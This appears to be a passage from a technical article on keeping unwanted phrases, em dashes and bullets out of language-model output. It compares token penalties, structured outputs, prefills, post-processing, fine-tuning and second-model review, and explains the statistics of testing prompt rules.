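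These percentages count only phrases on the original list, so a model could score well while picking up new clichés. The software can repeat the comparison with human writing and add new phrases to the list, but the published settings for the 2,000-phrase list add none after the first round. There is some evidence that the retrained Gemma did not replace its old clichés wholesale with new ones, because its most overused words were closer to those of human authors than any other tested model's were. But only language models judged quality, and Paech and colleagues recommend repeating the judging with human readers.

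Liquid AI, which develops small models, adapted the method to stop reasoning models from getting stuck in loops by training on the token where each loop begins.

### A list of banned words in the prompt

Paech and colleagues did not test how well a prompt instruction removes the same phrases. They write only that such instructions have "limited efficacy" and may backfire. Their results therefore show that the sampler and FTPO work, but not how much better they work than a prompt.

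The nearest comparison is a small test by the software developer Schmalbach, described in *I Tried to Make AI Writing Sound Human by Banning AI Words*. GPT-5.6 Sol edited five articles with an ordinary prompt and five with a prompt that also listed 93 words to avoid. The listed words appeared 11 times in the first group and once in the second. But two articles in the second group lost or changed information, while all five in the first kept their meaning.

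Schmalbach also tried penalising the tokens directly, using DeepSeek V4 Flash because GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't accept token penalties. Eight articles contained 264 uses of the listed words, and 180 remained after the model edited the articles with a penalty of 8 on each listed token. The edits changed the meaning of one article and made another ungrammatical, turning "That detail matters because" into "That details why". Without the penalty, one of the eight edited articles failed the same checks. The two tests used different models and articles, so they can't show whether the prompt or the penalty works better, but both controls sometimes damaged the text.

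### What other controls can guarantee

The table compares five ways to get an answer without em dashes or bullet points.

| Control | What it guarantees | What it can damage | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token penalty | At full strength, almost none of the listed tokens | Grammar, meaning and words that share a token | Developers using many open models and a few older commercial ones |
| Structured outputs | The layout of the answer, but not the punctuation inside it | Reasoning and prose in some models | Developers using APIs that support them |
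| Correction afterwards | None of the characters the program replaces | Sentence structure, quotations and code | Anyone who can edit the text before readers see it |
| Second model | Nothing by itself | Meaning, speed and cost | Any developer |
| Fine-tuning | Nothing, but it can make a habit much rarer | Other abilities and habits | Anyone with the weights or access to a training service |

Fine-tuning can remove most instances of a habit and still leave it in many answers. Suppose a model uses 10 em dashes per 1,000 words and fine-tuning removes 90 per cent of them. A 500-word answer then contains 0.5 on average, and under the Poisson assumption used earlier, 39 per cent of answers that long still contain at least one.

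### Penalising tokens

OpenAI calls its token penalty logit bias. A developer gives each listed token a number from −100 to 100, and the software adds that number to the token's logit before the model chooses each token. A value of −100 divides the token's odds by exp(100), a 44-digit number, so the token practically never appears.

Smaller penalties can be weak. Schmalbach's penalty of 8 divides the odds of a token by about 3,000, yet two thirds of the listed words remained. This is probably because a model editing a text mostly copies it. If the model gives the next word of the original a probability of 99.99 per cent, that word's log-odds are 9.2. Subtracting 8 leaves 1.2, or a probability of 77 per cent. But copying can't be the whole explanation, because raising the penalty from 4 to 12 in other tests did not consistently remove more words. At 100 the words disappeared, but the model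 repeated the same text until it ran out of space.

Banning one token also makes every other token more likely. If the banned token had probability b, each remaining token's probability is divided by 1 − b. The following invented figures show two models choosing punctuation at the same point in a sentence.

| Next mark | Mild habit, before | Mild habit, after | Strong habit, before | Strong habit, after |
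|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em dash | 60% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| Comma | 25% | 62.5% | 2% | 40% |
| Full stop | 13% | 32.5% | 1% | 20% |
| En dash | 2% | 5% | 2% | 40% |

The en dash starts at 2 per cent in both models. Banning the em dash raises it to 5 per cent in the first model and 40 per cent in the second. The stronger the habit, the more a ban increases the use of close substitutes. If the developer then bans the en dash, the model may use two hyphens.

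Banning a word through its tokens is hard because different tokens can produce the same text. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 outputs non-English words when logit_bias is set*, a developer asked GPT-4o to write "Hello World" and banned the two tokens for those words. The model wrote the phrase in lower case with other tokens. The developer banned those as well, and the model wrote "Hello World" again using six other tokens.

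A single character can belong to many tokens. Paech's script *squash the em-dash* bans 54 tokens to keep long dashes out of one version of GPT-4o. They include en dashes, rows of dashes and tokens that join a dash to a word, such as "—and" and "—the". The script still allows hyphens, so the model can put spaces around a hyphen and use it as a dash.

A penalty works the same way whether the replacement is good or bad. In OpenAI's example, banning "pot" from a recipe may produce "saucepan", which is harmless. In Schmalbach's articles, the penalty removed "appears" from a cautious claim, which made the claim a firm one.

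Lack of access to token penalties has become a larger obstacle. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, listed them as unsupported on reasoning models in July 2025. Schmalbach tried them on nine OpenAI models, from GPT-5.2 Chat to GPT-5.6, and all nine rejected them. Anthropic's API doesn't offer them. However, on 29 July 2026, OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, listed 115 models that accept them. Schmalbach found that one of the listed models rejected them, and that another model accepted them but a full ban had no effect.

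### Forcing a schema

With structured outputs, the developer supplies a schema that describes the fields an answer must contain. At each step, the software excludes any token that would break the schema by setting its probability to zero, then rescales the remaining probabilities. Other software can then read the answer. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists several recent Claude models that support the feature.

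A schema could require an answer to be a list of paragraphs, each stored as text, which the product could then display as plain paragraphs. But the text could still contain em dashes or lines that begin with hyphens. A formal grammar can also exclude individual characters. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes how developers can supply a grammar for the text GPT-5 sends to a tool. A grammar that excluded em dashes would make close substitutes more likely, as a token penalty does.

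Requiring a format can make answers worse. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, gave ten models maths, science and logic problems, and compared answers in ordinary text with answers in four formats. In the six open models, asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points. Enforcing the format in the software lowered it by another 1.6 points, so most of the loss came from the instruction.

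Results varied among commercial models. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better with a required format. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, did worse with XML, a format that labels each part of a text. Its maths score fell by 2.7 points when prompts asked for XML and by 59.4 points when the software enforced it.

The format of an essay can also affect its prose. When Qwen3-32B had to write in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting, its writing score fell from 56.7 to 49.9. The score was no better when Lee and colleagues removed the notation and had the prose judged again. But when the model wrote freely and then converted its text to LaTeX, the score fell by only 0.5 points. A developer who needs both good prose and a strict format may do better with two steps.

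*Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports a more favourable result for enforcement, with enforced answers consistently beating unenforced ones when the prompt and format were the same. Differences in scoring may explain part of the disagreement, because Lee and colleagues gave credit for correct answers in a broken format, which removes one of the main benefits of enforcement.

A valid format also doesn't guarantee correct content. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models on extracting information. Every model produced valid answers more than 84 per cent of the time, but none filled in more than 80.4 per cent of the values correctly. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns of cases it calls "wrong answer, valid schema", and argues that the risk is greatest in small models, which may need to work through a problem before filling in the fields.

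### The end of prefilled answers in Claude

Developers used to also be able to control the form of Claude's answers with a prefill, where the developer writes the first words of the reply and the model continues from there. A reply that already begins "Here is the requested summary:" skips the chatty introduction, and one that begins with an opening brace will probably continue as structured data. A prefill can be more effective than an instruction because the model treats the words as the start of its own answer. But it fixes only the beginning, so it can't keep em dashes out of later paragraphs.

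Anthropic withdrew this feature for Mythos Preview and for models from Claude 4.6 onwards. If a developer sends these models a partial reply to continue, the API returns an error. Anthropic says most uses no longer need the feature because newer models follow instructions better. The change prevents developers from running a backtracking sampler on these models, since the sampler depends on continuing partial replies.

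Anthropic recommends structured outputs for fixed formats. To avoid introductions, it suggests a system prompt that tells Claude to respond directly and not to begin with phrases such as "Here is...". If an occasional introduction still appears, Anthropic advises developers to remove it in post-processing, using software that edits the text after the model has written it.

### Correcting and checking the finished text

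A program can guarantee that an answer contains no em dashes by replacing every one before the reader sees it. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model, the prompt or the length of the conversation. Choosing a good replacement is harder. Consider two sentences:

- "The drug works—it halves the risk." A comma would join two complete sentences incorrectly, so a full stop or colon is better.
- "Three cities—Paris, Rome and Oslo—made bids." With commas, a reader might at first take this for a longer list. Brackets are clearer.

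The program also needs exceptions for quotations, where an em dash belongs to the original author, and for computer code, which can break when a character changes. Bullets are harder to correct than dashes because removing the markers leaves fragments, and turning those into prose requires deciding how the points relate.

A second model can check drafts for broken rules. Anthropic describes a common arrangement in which Claude writes a draft, reviews it against stated criteria and then revises it, with a separate request for each step. The reviewer can also make mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 per cent of drafts break a rule, and the reviewer catches 95 per cent of those but also flags 5 per cent of good drafts. Only 0.5 per cent of answers still break the rule, but 4.5 per cent go through a needless revision that might change their meaning. A model that reviews its own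 drafts may also miss the faults it tends to produce.

A program is better suited to checking for em dashes because it can find every one. A developer could have the program find the dashes, the model rewrite only the sentences that contain them, and the program check again. If 40 per cent of drafts contain a dash and each rewrite fails 10 per cent of the time, 4 per cent of answers still have one after the first rewrite and 0.4 per cent after the second. The program can then replace any remaining dashes mechanically. This is crude, but in a product with a million answers a day it would affect only 4,000 of them.

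Software can also limit a model's actions. Anthropic warns that its sample instructions about payments guide Claude but don't "enforce anything", so a person should approve each call to a tool that can move money. If an agent must never make payments, Anthropic recommends not giving it any tool that can make them.

### Comparing answers with and without a rule

To find out whether a prompt rule works, a developer has to run the same inputs with and without the rule. Real messages from users make better test inputs than invented ones. The test set should include long conversations and cases where the rule ought to give way, such as a request for a bulleted list or a quotation that contains an em dash. Everything else the model receives should match the live product.

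Tests of a rule against em dashes and bullets might check for side effects by measuring the use of en dashes and double hyphens, answer length, factual accuracy, and whether readers can still follow a set of instructions.

Testing both versions on the same inputs makes side effects easier to detect. Lee and colleagues applied McNemar's test, which uses only the questions where the two versions differ. Suppose a developer asks 200 questions, and the rule turns 12 correct answers into wrong ones and 4 wrong answers into correct ones, so accuracy falls by 4 percentage points. If the rule made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would still occur about 8 per cent of the time. With twice as many questions and a split of 24 to 8, that chance falls below 1 per cent.

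Individual answers can change far more than the average score. When the prompt asked for a format, the open models that Lee and colleagues tested got 24 per cent of the questions wrong that they had answered correctly in ordinary text. Improvements on other questions offset most of this loss in the average. Some answers would also differ between two runs of the same prompt, so a developer can run the unchanged prompt twice to see how much variation comes from chance.

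Detecting rare side effects takes large samples. If a rule doubles the share of wrongly refused requests from 1 to 2 per cent, the expected difference between 100 answers with the rule and 100 without it is one refusal. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase, a developer using separate sets of inputs needs about 2,300 answers from each version of the prompt.

### How many answers to test

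A test in which nothing goes wrong is weaker evidence than it appears. If the true rate of violations is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent answers is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean test, a developer can set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

With 300 clean answers, p is 0.0099, so the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true violation rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. In a product that gives a million answers a day, that still allows about 10,000 daily violations. The real number may be much lower, or zero, but the developer can't establish that from 300 answers.

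A convenient approximation is that the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of clean answers.

| Clean answers in the test | Highest rate still plausible | Violations a day in a million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A single violation in the 300 answers raises the upper limit to about 1.6 per cent.

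The calculation assumes that the answers are independent, but answers from the same conversation are not, because a model that breaks a rule once tends to break it again. If the 300 answers come from 30 conversations, and the model either follows the rule throughout a conversation or breaks it throughout, the test contains only 30 independent results and the upper limit rises to almost 10 per cent.

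The test questions must also resemble real use. Suppose a rule against bullets always fails on recipes, which make up 2 per cent of requests, or 20,000 a day. A random sample of 300 requests would include about six recipes and almost certainly reveal the problem, while a hand-picked set with no recipes would miss it, however large the set was.

If a program can count something, a developer can avoid this uncertainty by checking every live answer. For qualities that need human judgement, such as whether a rewritten paragraph still makes sense, people still have to check samples.

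### Testing again after every model change

A developer should keep the test inputs and earlier results, and run the same comparison whenever the model, the prompt or the surrounding software changes. Programmers call this a regression test because it detects things that used to work and no longer do. The test should include the prompt without the rule, since the rule may no longer be necessary on a new model, as with Anthropic's sample rule against lists on Fable 5.1.

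Controls outside the prompt need the same tests. A developer who switched from an older Claude model to Claude 4.6 would no longer be able to prefill answers, and one who switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 Chat would lose token penalties. These failures are easy to notice because the API returns an error. It is more dangerous when a control fails without an error, as Schmalbach's ban did on one model. Before relying on a penalty, Schmalbach banned the listed words at full strength and checked that they disappeared.

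A list of penalised tokens can also become wrong without warning. Each token has a number, and OpenAI notes that these numbers depend on the model. If a developer reuses the 54 numbers for GPT-4o's dashes with a model that divides text differently, the software may ban 54 unrelated pieces of text and still allow the em dash.
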